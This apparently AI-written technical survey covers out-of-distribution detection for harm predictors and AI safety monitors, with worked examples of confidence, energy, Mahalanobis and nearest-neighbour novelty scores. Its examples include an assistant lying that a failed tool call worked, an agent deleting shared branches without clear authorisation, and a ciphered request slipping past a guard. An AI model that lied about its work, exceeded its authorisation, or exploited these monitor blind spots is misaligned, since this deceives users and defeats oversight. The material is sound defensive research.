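# Detecting novel inputs on which a learned harm predictor should not be trusted

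## Harm predictors and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

A harm predictor is a learned model that estimates the probability of harm from a situation, a text or a proposed action. Developers place such models between an AI system and the people or machines it affects, and when the estimate passes a set threshold, software blocks the message or halts the action. Developers train the predictor on a finite set of past cases, but in use it also receives inputs from outside the source of those cases. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) and call inputs from the same source in-distribution. On OOD inputs, the estimate can be badly wrong while appearing as confident as it does on in-distribution inputs.

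Methods for this problem pair the harm estimate with a novelty score, which is any number meant to rise as an input becomes less like the training data. When the score is too high, the system can abstain, which means it discards the prediction and hands the decision to a fallback such as blocking, human review or a safe default action.

### Reading conversations and checking actions

A guard model is a harm predictor that labels a language model's conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a typical one in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They gave a pretrained language model a final layer that outputs a probability, then trained it further on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. Other guards, such as the one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), return a probability at every token (word fragment) of a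 reply, so that the surrounding software can cut the reply off midway.

Other harm predictors assess an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now runs by default with a classifier that reviews shell commands, web requests and similar actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study where 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%, though the testers worked in a mock environment with no code of their own at stake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the kind of case the classifier has to handle, in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the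 local copies.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for checking actions, "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, ideally a formal proof, otherwise a bound on the probability of a violation. For the branch deletion, the world model would have to represent which branches exist nowhere else, the specification would forbid an unauthorised and irreversible loss of work, and the verifier would bound the probability of such a loss.

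The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so a lot depends on where that model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options from Level 0, with no world model at all, to Level 5, where the specification covers every possible world and needs none. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Engineers can write accurate models of aircraft controllers by hand, but for human users or the world economy the authors expect that a machine may have to learn the model. A learned world model together with a specification makes a harm predictor. For an action $a$ in situation $s$, it adds up the probabilities of all the predicted futures $s'$ that break the specification:

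$$P(\text{harm}\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\ \text{violating}} P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$$

Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate how an imperfect world model weakens a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a plan proven safe over $n$ steps is safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that lower bound is about 37%. The bound on $\varepsilon$ must hold in the situations the system will meet, but one measured in familiar situations may not hold in new ones. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods tend to be "confidently incorrect in novel situations".

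Several projects have taken up parts of the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's action violates some plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. LawZero, the non-profit behind the current version, describes it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *DreamGuard* (2026) is closer to practice. It uses a learned world model to track the steps of a tool-using agent and is meant to trigger an intervention before the first hazardous step. The British research agency ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024 with the aim that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". *Safeguarded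 AI programme thesis v2* reports that ARIA's thinking has since shifted, and the agency's *Safeguarded AI* page now gives the £59 million programme the goal of using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

### Why a good test score says little

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the labelled cases. Many rules fit those cases equally well but give different outputs on kinds of input that the cases leave out, so the training score doesn't show which rule the model has learned. Developers hold back some cases for testing, which exposes plain memorisation, but test cases from the same source leave out the same kinds of input, so the test doesn't show how the model handles those inputs.

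In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a guard trained on conventionally arranged data learned to base its output on the user's prompt and neglect the reply it was meant to check. That shortcut presumably works most of the time, since dangerous replies tend to follow dangerous prompts, but the guard correctly handled only 13.9% of matched pairs containing one safe and one unsafe reply. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that guard models trained only to predict a label learn to rely on shortcut features and become overconfident.

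Feng and colleagues arranged for such a gap on purpose. In their training data every call that an assistant made to an external tool succeeded, and the conversation counted as safe. They then tested conversations in which a call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked. The guard had in effect learned that tool calls are safe, and it let the lie through. Across seven kinds of failure missing from its training data it caught 31.3% on average, against 90.8% of the familiar kind. (The average of 38.8% that the paper prints includes the familiar kind as an eighth set.)

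The world can also change after a fair test, so that the data no longer represent it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. The failure rate implied by that record would no longer hold if human drivers got used to such cars and started to drive more aggressively around them. Because powerful AI itself creates unprecedented situations, they advise developers to assume that the distribution will shift.

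*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a further problem with action predictors. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted outcomes tends to favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If an agent compares a thousand plans and runs the one with the lowest harm estimate, that plan may be safe, or the model may have underestimated its harm. The model's average accuracy over the thousand plans is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the chosen one. A person can also search for these underestimates deliberately. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs knowing how both the predictor and the novelty detector work.

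An engineer can read a hand-written rule to see whether it covers a new case, but a trained neural network is a black box. Anyone who has the model file can print its outputs and, often, all its internal values, which several novelty scores use. But nobody can reliably explain from this information why the model answers as it does. Bengio and colleagues note that the weights and activations of current networks are not interpretable by default, even though the networks generalise very well to data from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues add that a world model that compresses its observations into an internal state may lose information about a hazard in a way that is hard to audit.

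### Novel, uncertain and wrong

A harm predictor can receive a novel input, be uncertain, or be wrong, meaning that its estimate is far from the rate at which such inputs actually lead to harm. Each of these can occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a guard model trained on English receives a harmless cooking question in Swahili and estimates a 0.01 probability of harm. The estimate is confident and correct, even though the input is novel. Now suppose an agent proposes to restart a shared server. The training data contain hundreds of such restarts, about half of which interrupted somebody's work, depending on who was connected. An estimate of 0.5 is maximally uncertain, but it is correct and the input is familiar. Finally, suppose the annotators of a training set did not recognise a coded slur and marked hundreds of abusive messages containing it as safe. When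 a new message contains the same slur, the guard wrongly returns 0.01, and a novelty detector cannot catch the error because the input is familiar.

Deployed systems also make errors on familiar inputs. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a forced overwrite of a repository's history, but then treated an earlier remark by the user as consent.

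The failed tool call is the most worrying case because the input is new and the estimate is wrong with no indication of uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that happens to have the features that separate the two animals. They object that uncertainty-based methods measure uncertainty about which known label fits, then use it to judge whether the input belongs to the known distribution.

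Some detectors deliberately use novelty as a proxy for harm. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the distribution of acceptable prompts, without harmful training examples, and flags any significant deviation as a potential threat. The paper reports large cuts in false alarms and says that a model trained on safe English text transferred to more than 14 languages. Using novelty this way can therefore work, at least when the representation of the text ignores harmless differences such as language. Otherwise, the detector can mistake those differences for harm. When Feng and colleagues added a distance-based novelty score to their guard, the combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

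### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

Under covariate shift, the form of the input changes but the rule for labelling it correctly stays the same. Li and colleagues give the example of moving from handwritten to typed characters. For harm predictors, examples include the Swahili question and a familiar delete command inside a Python script. Under semantic shift, the input is a new kind of case. In image classification, this means it belongs to a class absent from training, so no available label is correct. For a harm predictor, either "safe" or "harmful" is always correct, but training may have given it no basis for choosing between them. The lie about the failed tool call is an example of semantic shift.

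A change of form and a new kind of case call for different remedies. Ideally, a predictor keeps working when only the form changes, and an alarm at every new accent or file format would be a nuisance. An alarm may be the best available outcome for a new kind of case. Li and colleagues point out that working through a change of form conflicts with detecting it, because designers build networks to give the same output when only the form changes, and such outputs are a poor signal of the change. Some real inputs are also hard to place in either category. A request in cipher for stolen card numbers is an old request in a new form, but for a guard that cannot decode it, it is effectively a new kind of case.

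Uncertainty divides as well. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain with unlimited training data, because the outcome itself varies. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could remove it. Take two models that fit the training data equally well. For the server restart, both return 0.5. For a command from an unfamiliar deployment tool, one returns 0.01 and the other 0.99. The average is 0.5 both times, so the average alone cannot separate the two situations. The standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues set out, can:

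$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the plausible models and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The remainder $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which model is right. The total is 1 bit in both situations. For the restart, all of it is aleatoric. For the unfamiliar tool, each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic.

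A practical way to look for that remainder is to train several models for the same task and measure how much their predictions differ, which is called ensemble disagreement. This disagreement disappears when all the models make the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues distinguish another source of doubt, "computational uncertainty", which comes from too little training computation and which further training can reduce without new real-world data.

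### From a score to a flag

A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold. Suppose an action predictor has scored 25 actions, and people later established their consequences. Twenty of the actions are of familiar kinds, and five use a cloud tool that doesn't appear in the training data.

| Actions | Harm estimate | Number | Actually harmful | Flag at 0.5? | Flag at 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
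| Familiar | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | no | no |
| Familiar | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | no | yes |
| Familiar | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Novel | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | no | no |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags. Among the familiar actions, 7 are harmful and 13 are acceptable. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags 4 of the 7 harmful actions (57% recall) and 1 of the 13 acceptable ones (8% FPR). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 86% and the FPR to 31%. The system flags none of the three harmful novel actions at either threshold.

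Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on the familiar actions: one in ten of those scored 0.1 did harm, as did two in five of those scored 0.4 and four in five of those scored 0.8. It assigns the novel actions a 10% probability of harm, but 60% of them did harm. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups inputs with similar scores and averages the gap between probability and frequency across the groups, weighted by size. The error over all 25 actions is 0.10, an average that obscures the gap of 0.50 on the five novel ones. For comparison, Lek and colleagues report an error of 0.0875 for their own guard and present it as a substantial improvement.

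Each action can also be given a novelty score. Suppose the 20 familiar actions score 1 to 20, and the five novel ones score 10.5, 16.5, 22, 25 and 30. AUROC is the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one, so chance is 0.5. Here the novel action scores higher in 86 of the 100 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs wrongly accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, here 19 of the 20. Two of the five novel actions fall below that threshold, so FPR@95 is 40%. (The "false positive" is a novel input that passes as familiar, the reverse of a false alarm about harm.) A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still accept many novel inputs, and neither measure shows whether those inputs are the harmful ones. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when uncertainty scores had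 to separate novel images from familiar ones that contained several objects.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and finds another route, while a miss can permanently destroy work. Anthropic nevertheless accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Its fast first filter blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, changed these rates to 0.4% and 17%, though the 17% is a rough estimate based on only 52 real dangerous actions. Anthropic made this trade because of the volume of actions. Over 10,000 benign actions, the second stage cuts interruptions from about 850 to about 40. Frequent interruptions also reduce safety when they go to people, and Anthropic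 found that users of manual review approved 97% of permission prompts.

If a miss causes a loss of $M$ and a false alarm a loss of $F$, flagging an action with harm probability $p$ has the lower expected loss when $pM > (1-p)F$, that is, when $p > F/(F+M)$. With $M = 4$ and $F = 1$, the threshold is 0.2, so this rule passes every action that the predictor in the table scored at 0.1. This is right for the ten familiar actions in that group, since passing them results in one miss and a loss of 4, while flagging all ten would have resulted in a loss of 9. Passing the five novel actions with the same score results in three misses and a loss of 12, while flagging all five would have resulted in a loss of 2.

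## Scores read from the predictor's own confidence

The novelty scores that take the least compute come from numbers that a harm predictor already computes to make its estimate. They rely on the assumption that a classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so low confidence can be a sign of novelty.

### Four scores from one set of outputs

For each label, the last layer of a classifier outputs a real number, the logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1:

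$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, to detect both wrong predictions and OOD inputs. Predictive entropy is the entropy of all the label probabilities. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, skipped the softmax and used the largest logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which combines all the logits. In symbols, and in the same order, the four are:

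$$\max_k p_k \qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k \qquad \max_k z_k \qquad E=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A low maximum probability or maximum logit suggests novelty, as does a high entropy or energy.

Suppose a guard model with two labels, safe and harmful, produces these logits for three messages. The first two are of familiar kinds, and the third is the lie about a failed tool call.

| Message | Logits (safe, harmful) | Maximum probability | Entropy (bits) | Maximum logit | Energy |
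|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe question | 6, 2 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 6 | −6.02 |
| Question about a drug dose | 3, 2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 3 | −3.31 |
| Lie about a failed tool call | 1, −3 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1 | −1.02 |

For the recipe question, $e^6$ is about 403.4 and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so the probability of "safe" is 403.4/410.8, or 0.98, and the energy is $-\ln 410.8$, or −6.02. Maximum probability and entropy score the lie the same as the recipe question and rank the dose question as the most novel. Maximum logit and energy instead rank the lie as the most novel.

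The scores disagree because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two labels there is just one difference, so the maximum probability is a function of the gap $d=|z_{\text{safe}}-z_{\text{harmful}}|$:

$$\max_k p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

With two labels, entropy falls steadily as the maximum probability rises from 0.5 to 1. The two scores therefore rank any set of inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR@95, so a developer of a two-label guard gains nothing by trying both. With three labels, the rankings can differ. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

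Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For the recipe question, −6.02 + 6 = −0.02, which is the natural logarithm of 0.98. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so these differences partly cancel in the sum. The softmax therefore loses information that either score has on its own. In one of their examples, a classifier of everyday objects had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

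On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, energy cut the average FPR@95 across six sets of novel images from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average and fell on two of the six sets. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the maximum logit beat earlier methods on all of their large-scale tasks, some with hundreds of classes.

It is unclear how much of this advantage carries over to harm predictors. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct label. But adding 100 to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine their overall level. It also doesn't directly constrain the logits of inputs outside the training data. The lie in the table has low logits only because the example assumes them. Many two-label classifiers also output a single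 logit, which corresponds to the signed gap between the two labels' logits. All four scores can then be calculated from the harm probability alone, so they add no information about the input.

A newer score has the same limit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that novel inputs tend to produce flatter logits, and scores each input by the average gap between the largest logit and the rest. With two labels, that average is $d$, so the score ranks inputs exactly as the softmax does.

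### Temperature changes the values but not the order

Confidence can be far too high and still rank inputs usefully. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 0.90, because confidence on the digits was usually even higher.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) correct the values with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. They choose $T$ on held-out labelled data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that is large when the correct label has a low probability. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error of one large network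 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Dividing all logits by the same positive number, the temperature, preserves their order, so the predicted label stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property in general, and that a higher temperature increases the entropy of a classifier's prediction.

With two labels, rescaling also keeps the inputs in the same order, because the rescaled confidence $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$ rises with $d$ at any temperature $T$. At $T=2$, the dose question drops from 0.73 to 0.62, and the recipe question and the lie both drop from 0.98 to 0.88, so the score still doesn't separate those two. Any threshold on the new values flags the same inputs as some threshold on the old ones, so AUROC and FPR@95 cannot improve.

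With three or more labels, changing the temperature can reorder inputs by confidence. For example, an input with logits (0, −2, −20) gets lower confidence than one with logits (0, −3.2, −3.2) at $T=1$ (0.88 versus 0.92), but higher confidence at $T=2$ (0.73 versus 0.71). This could happen in a guard that has separate labels for fraud and violence, but the benefit of reordering this way is usually small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared methods for deciding which predictions to reject. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the quality of those decisions largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks helped the most, because it reorders the predictions.

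The harm probability must still be accurate when a system compares it with a threshold derived from costs, such as $F/(F+M)$. But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted to familiar messages may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large family of networks, confidence grows as an input moves away from everything in the training set.

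A ReLU unit passes a positive number through unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. The on-off pattern of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within a region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z_k(x)=v_k\cdot x+a_k$.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually reaches one that it never leaves. From there on, the difference between two logits is

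$$z_1(\alpha x)-z_2(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_1-v_2)\cdot x+(a_1-a_2)$$

Unless $(v_1-v_2)\cdot x$ is zero, the size of this difference grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases, and the confidence approaches 1. For example, if the slope $(v_1-v_2)\cdot x$ is 0.5 and the constant is −1, the difference is 4 at $\alpha=10$ and 9 at $\alpha=20$, and the confidence rises from 0.98 to 0.9999.

The same argument works for any number of labels, under a mild condition on the weights. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the slope by $T$ just moves the input further out to reach the same confidence. The maximum logit and energy aren't dependable either. If the top logit rises along the line, the energy falls, and the input looks more familiar the further out it goes.

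Hein and colleagues also tested this on trained networks by scaling up images of random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Real pixels have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images. But when they clipped the scaled noise back into that range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on over 98% of the images.

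Among harm predictors, the theorem is most relevant to action predictors with unbounded numerical inputs, such as the number of files a command deletes or the size of a payment. A job a thousand times larger than any in the training data could put a ReLU network's input far along such a line. The theorem does not cover guard models built on language models, because they read text from a fixed vocabulary and contain operations that are not piecewise linear. They can still be confidently wrong on novel text, as the failed tool call showed, but for other reasons.

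Not all classifiers show this effect. Hein and colleagues prove that when a network is built from units that respond to the distance from stored training points, its class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

### Uncertainty about the label and novelty of the input

Li and colleagues object to uncertainty-based methods because confidence reflects which known label fits an input, not whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. This objection applies to all four scores. Training a classifier only on familiar data does not specifically teach it to tell familiar inputs from novel ones.

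These scores had an AUROC of about 0.6 at separating familiar images that contained several objects from novel images. The familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and the novel ones came from ImageNet-OOD, which has images from other classes. One problem is that a detector that relies on confidence would flag many of the familiar images because more than one label fits them. The server restart that does harm half the time would cause the same kind of false alarm.

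To show the opposite failure, they trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, and its confidences completely overlapped those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups. A guard that labels inputs only as "safe" or "harmful" is a similar two-label classifier.

The problem persists in much larger models. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three sets of novel images: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and plants and animals. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for each of the other three scores, so most of the novel images passed as familiar. The largest model, trained on internet-scale data, did better, but on ImageNet-OOD it still accepted 56% of the novel images by softmax probability and 45% by maximum logit.

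They also tested BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar pairs was 96.3%. On SNLI, a set of novel sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR@95 was between 0.950 and 0.957 for all four scores. That is no better than chance, since a score unrelated to novelty would also accept 95% of novel inputs at this threshold. For QNLI, a second novel set based on questions about Wikipedia text, the paper's discussion gives an FPR@95 above 0.92, but its table lists values from 0.83 to 0.88. Even the lower figures mean that the scores missed more than four in five novel inputs.

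The SNLI figure is weaker evidence against a harm predictor than it appears, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and high confidence is appropriate wherever BART still answers correctly. QNLI is a better test of a new kind of case, because the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which BART did not learn to do.

### Catching errors without recognising novelty

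These scores remain in use partly because they need only one pass through the network, no stored training data and no further training. Li and colleagues call the simple methods "still highly competitive" on standard benchmarks, so their criticism applies to the more elaborate alternatives too.

A system can also sometimes use confidence to decide when to trust a harm predictor without detecting whether the input is novel. If confidence is low on the inputs the predictor gets wrong, the system can abstain on those and keep the correct predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on a text classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative. Confidence separated its correct predictions from its errors with an AUROC of 0.82. It separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95, though this was a simple classifier that averaged word representations.

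Checks that take more computation than softmax probability are often worse at finding errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and measured how stable the prediction was. On clean images, this stability score was worse than softmax probability at detecting errors in every family of models. For one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times the computation. Stability added information on some noisy images and on images altered by an attacker, where confidence was misleading. *VOLTA* (2026) reports from earlier research that many methods that beat softmax probability at detecting novelty are worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions on familiar data.

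The defence is weakest for new kinds of harm. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort images into broad categories, then tested them on subtypes missing from training, such as new kinds of dog. Each new subtype still belonged to one of the trained categories, just as a new type of fraud is still harmful. For one standard network on 25 ImageNet categories, accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Confidence also became worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. On three of the four groups of data, the AUROC for detecting errors dropped by 0.15 to 0.18, which rescaling the confidence values could not repair.

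Su and colleagues then blurred and otherwise degraded familiar images until accuracy fell as much as it had on the new subtypes. The degraded images reduced confidence by 17.3 points on average, and the new subtypes by only 9.9. If harm predictors behave the same way, a garbled message will lower their confidence more than a new kind of fraud written in ordinary prose, even when they are equally likely to misjudge both.

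## Scores based on distance from the training data

A new kind of fraud may lower a guard model's confidence only slightly, because confidence is computed from the logits alone. Earlier layers compute many more numbers, and several novelty scores measure how far an input's numbers are from those produced by the training data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that all such methods rely on some geometric separation between familiar and novel data.

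### Fitting a Gaussian to the activations

The last hidden layer of a network turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called activations or features. The logits are a linear function of $\phi(x)$, so it contains everything the classifier uses to choose a label. A developer collects the features by running every training example through the trained network once and storing the results.

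Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarised the stored features with one Gaussian distribution per label. Each label $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, the average of its training examples. All labels share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely each feature varies around its label's mean and which features rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from a mean in units of this variation. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

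$$M(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a guard has only two features, with a mean of (0, 0) for safe messages and (3, 3) for harmful ones. Each feature has a variance of 1 around each mean, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If a message differs from a mean by $u$ in the first feature and $v$ in the second, its squared distance from that mean is $(u^2+v^2-1.6uv)/0.36$.

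| Message | Features | Squared distance to "safe" | Squared distance to "harmful" | Novelty score | Confidence in "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.11 | 4.44 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| B | (1, −1) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.993 |

Messages A and B are at the same Euclidean distance from the "safe" mean, but B breaks the usual pattern because one feature is high while the other is low. If the Gaussian fits, 57% of safe messages have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as A's, and only 0.7% have one at least as large as B's.

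The last column shows why this score can catch inputs that confidence misses. Lee and colleagues note that Gaussians with a shared covariance give label probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier. When the two labels are equally common, the log-odds are half the difference between the two squared distances, which is 1.67 for A and 5 for B. Confidence is therefore higher for B, even though it is the stranger message. The Mahalanobis score instead uses the smaller of the two distances.

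For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of house numbers, the FPR@95 was 67.5% with maximum softmax probability and 45.5% with this score. Lee and colleagues reduced it to 3.6% by nudging each image towards its nearest class before scoring it and by combining distances from several layers. They fitted the layer weights on validation samples, so the 3.6% partly reflects tuning.

### Where the Gaussian fits badly

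Müller and Hein (2025) asked in *Mahalanobis++* why the score works well on some networks and poorly on others. If hundreds of features followed a Gaussian, the length of the feature vector would hardly vary within a label. In the networks where the score did badly, the lengths varied far more, and the score largely depended on them. Inputs with short feature vectors received small distances whether they were novel or not, so plain black images, which produce weak activations, could pass as familiar.

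The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussian. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of novel images, this lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The average for maximum softmax probability was 52.7%. Even the best network accepted 17.7% of the novel images. A network's accuracy poorly predicted how well it would detect novel images. Without the correction, one network with 87.1% accuracy accepted 58.2% of the images in a carefully cleaned novel set, while another with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3%.

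*MahaVar* (2026) refines the method by using the variance of an input's distances to the different classes. A guard with two labels would gain little, because the variance of two distances depends only on their difference, as does the guard's confidence.

A single label can also cover several separate clusters. *Rainproof* (2022) found that the features of models that generate text form multiple clusters, which one Gaussian fits badly. The label "safe" probably has the same problem, since it covers recipes, program code and much else. Suppose a feature is near −3 for half of the safe messages and near 3 for the other half. The fitted mean is 0, far from any safe message, so a novel message with a value of 0 gets the lowest possible novelty score.

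Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem because it assumes no particular shape for the training data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all feature vectors to length 1 and score a new input by its distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. They chose $k=50$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With $k=1$, a single stray training example could make any input near it look familiar. The threshold can be set using only familiar data, for instance at the value that accepts 95% of it. The system has to store the features of every training example, but Sun and colleagues note that current software can search billions of them in milliseconds.

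On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR@95 of 29%, against 38% for the Mahalanobis score without length correction. But the Mahalanobis score was much better on house numbers (9% against 28%) and much worse on pictures of places (84% against 48%). On Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the corrected Mahalanobis score did better on average, with 34.9% against 48.9% for nearest neighbours. A developer who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like has little basis for choosing between the two methods.

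### Distinctions that the network discards

Distances between features can reflect only the differences that the features preserve. A classifier is trained to separate its labels, so it may never learn to represent differences that have little effect on its training loss because they don't help with this. If a novel input and a familiar one produce the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* calls this problem "feature collapse".

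Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, presumably because the network had learned to separate animals from vehicles and its training did not require telling cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score distinguished the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

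Guard models may lose distinctions in a similar way when developers adapt a general language model to this one task. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) reports that such training distorts features unrelated to the task and makes novel text harder to detect. Developers can instead compute distances using the features of the original language model, which this training has not altered.

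To estimate how much information the features lack, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates familiar images from novel ones using the features of four ImageNet classifiers. They trained it on examples of both kinds, although a real detector would not have the novel ones. They then measured the oracle's AUROC on new images and treated its shortfall from 1 as error that no feature-based score could remove. The oracle only approximates this limit, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate some images that a linear one cannot. On the harder sets, even the oracle did not fully separate familiar images from novel ones.

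Larger networks trained on more varied data preserve more distinctions, but the improvement is slow. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5% for the largest of the twelve networks that Li and colleagues compared.

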